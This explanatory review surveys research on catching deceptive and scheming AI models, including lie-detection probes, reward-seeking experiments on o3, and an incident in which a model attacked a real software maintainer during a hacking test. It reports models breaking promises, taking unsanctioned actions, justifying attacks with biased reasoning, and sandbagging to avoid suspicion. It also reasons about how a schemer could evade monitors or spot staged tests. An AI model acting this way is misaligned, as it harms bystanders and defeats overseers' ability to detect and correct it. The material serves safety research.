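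*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined stricter thresholds using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models wrote themselves. When the threshold allowed 1% false positives on ordinary instructions, earlier probes of Apollo's general type did little better than chance on most of the benchmark's datasets.

In one dataset that closely resembles sandbagging, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, far worse than guessing. A probe at a middle layer ranked the answers well but flagged none of the lies at the 1% threshold. This can happen when the threshold is set on a different dataset and all the scores fall below it.

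Some of these lies match honest answers word for word. Llama wrote "I do not know the answer" falsely in 78 cases and truthfully in 112. To separate the false denials from the true ones, Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denial after each. They then calculated the difference in average activations between the two groups. This difference separated true from false denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

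Across the benchmark, none of the six detectors tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model at a 1% false-positive rate. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, fewer than 5% of the answers flagged by the best detector would actually be lies.

A model that lied often would still risk detection. If each lie had a 47% chance of being detected, five independent lies would trigger at least one flag 96% of the time, compared with 5% for five honest answers. But a probe that misses a particular kind of lie may miss it every time, and a model that waits may need to lie only once.

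### Honest, or honest when graded

Training could make these problems worse. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, so the model may learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, both tendencies produce the same results, so training has nothing to correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by making the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intent.

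Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. The first copy should behave more honestly if the model follows its developers, and the second should if it follows the grader.

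To check the method, they first applied it to models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, but it often failed for a model trained to please users. They then used it on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

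| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The middle column shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. An evaluator who saw only the last column would conclude that training had made the model more honest, because broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

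The experiment can therefore distinguish a model that follows its developers from one that follows its grader, as long as the new beliefs take hold, but it can't show why a model follows the grader. The model might seek high scores as its final aim or as a way to avoid changes to some other aim. The second motive would be much closer to scheming.

Some models also recognised this kind of test. In one example, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users. The o3 results come from unreleased versions, and the invented documents may have made honesty more prominent in general.

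Apollo and OpenAI had seen signs of the same problem in a 2025 study that trained models not to scheme. According to Højmark and colleagues, the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when a model was more aware of its graders. A fall in covert actions after such training could mean that the model has become more honest, or that it has become better at noticing when its honesty is being tested. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how the model acts when it doesn't think anyone is grading its honesty.

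### Claude models in simulated attacks

AISI met this difficulty when it investigated Anthropic's Claude models in 2026. In July, during a hacking exercise with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

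In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited the summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

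With more than about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet with 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked after saying, in separate questioning, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear inconsistency between answers and actions in just three models. Such an inconsistency can expose a model, because an auditor can compare what it says with what it does. It also makes asking a model about its conduct a poor substitute for watching it.

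Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. When asked directly about this, it pointed in 90% of its answers to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers have such a file. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They think the model was probably trying to finish its assigned task, so this is better evidence of biased reasoning than of scheming. But a monitor that trusts a model's written reasoning could miss both. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made the attack seem acceptable.

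The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, running each exercise several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
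| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 had the same result but mostly gave different reasons for it. GPT-5.5 might attack if the barriers disappeared. A monitor that recorded only attacks would not distinguish the two models.

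The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more aware that the exercise might be a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment.

A simple calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test and attacks at a fixed rate $m$ when it doesn't. If it recognises a share $a$ of tests, the observed rate is

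$$(1-a)\,m.$$

Mythos 5 has an observed rate of 60% and an $a$ of 2%, so its $m$ is about 61%. Opus 5 would have to recognise more than 98% of the tests for awareness alone to lower that rate to its own 1%. If it recognised fewer, something else must also have lowered the rate. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, in which case estimating $a$ from its written reasoning gives too low a value.

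Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could be harmed. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Mythos 5 had treated a real person as simulated, so a model that attacks because it thinks nobody can be harmed might also do so outside a test.

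In other tests, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It couldn't rule out that awareness of the tests had changed their behaviour.

### Whether a capable schemer would give itself away

There are good reasons to expect a capable schemer to match honest behaviour. Cedar shows that a model can imitate a weaker one without leaving signs in its text, even on tasks outside its training. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is the same kind of mimicry as on Renren or Yelp, and the model apparently did it without being trained to imitate a weaker one.

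Training may favour models that hide their misbehaviour well. If developers penalise only the misbehaviour they can see, a model that misbehaves only when unobserved gets the same reward as an honest one. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests.

However, the Mythos model put its reason into words, and Cedar avoided doing so only because the red team had already decided when and how it should underperform. A schemer without built-in instructions would have to decide for itself which abilities to hide and how badly to perform. If that takes careful reasoning and the model reasons in writing, a monitor can read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think this may be the best hope of catching real sandbaggers.

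A model's activations may show some of what it doesn't put in writing. Højmark and colleagues report that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader when neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one. Such signs don't prove a hidden aim, because an honest model may also know that it has a grader.

Pretending to be less capable can also have drawbacks for a model. If it deliberately performs badly in training, the training may remove that behaviour, but performing well to avoid this reveals the ability it was hiding. It could try to perform well only on tasks that developers can check and underperform on the rest, such as open-ended research, where nobody has a correct answer to train it on.

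A schemer that waits also has to tell real opportunities from staged ones. Suppose developers stage nine for every real one, and the model judges correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 opportunities, it would recognise 9 of the 10 real ones but also mistake 9 of the 90 staged ones for real. If it acted whenever an opportunity looked real, it would be caught about half the time. At 99% accuracy, about 92% of the opportunities that looked real would be real. The developers could bring that share back down to about half by staging 99 opportunities for every real one, provided the extra tests were no easier to recognise.
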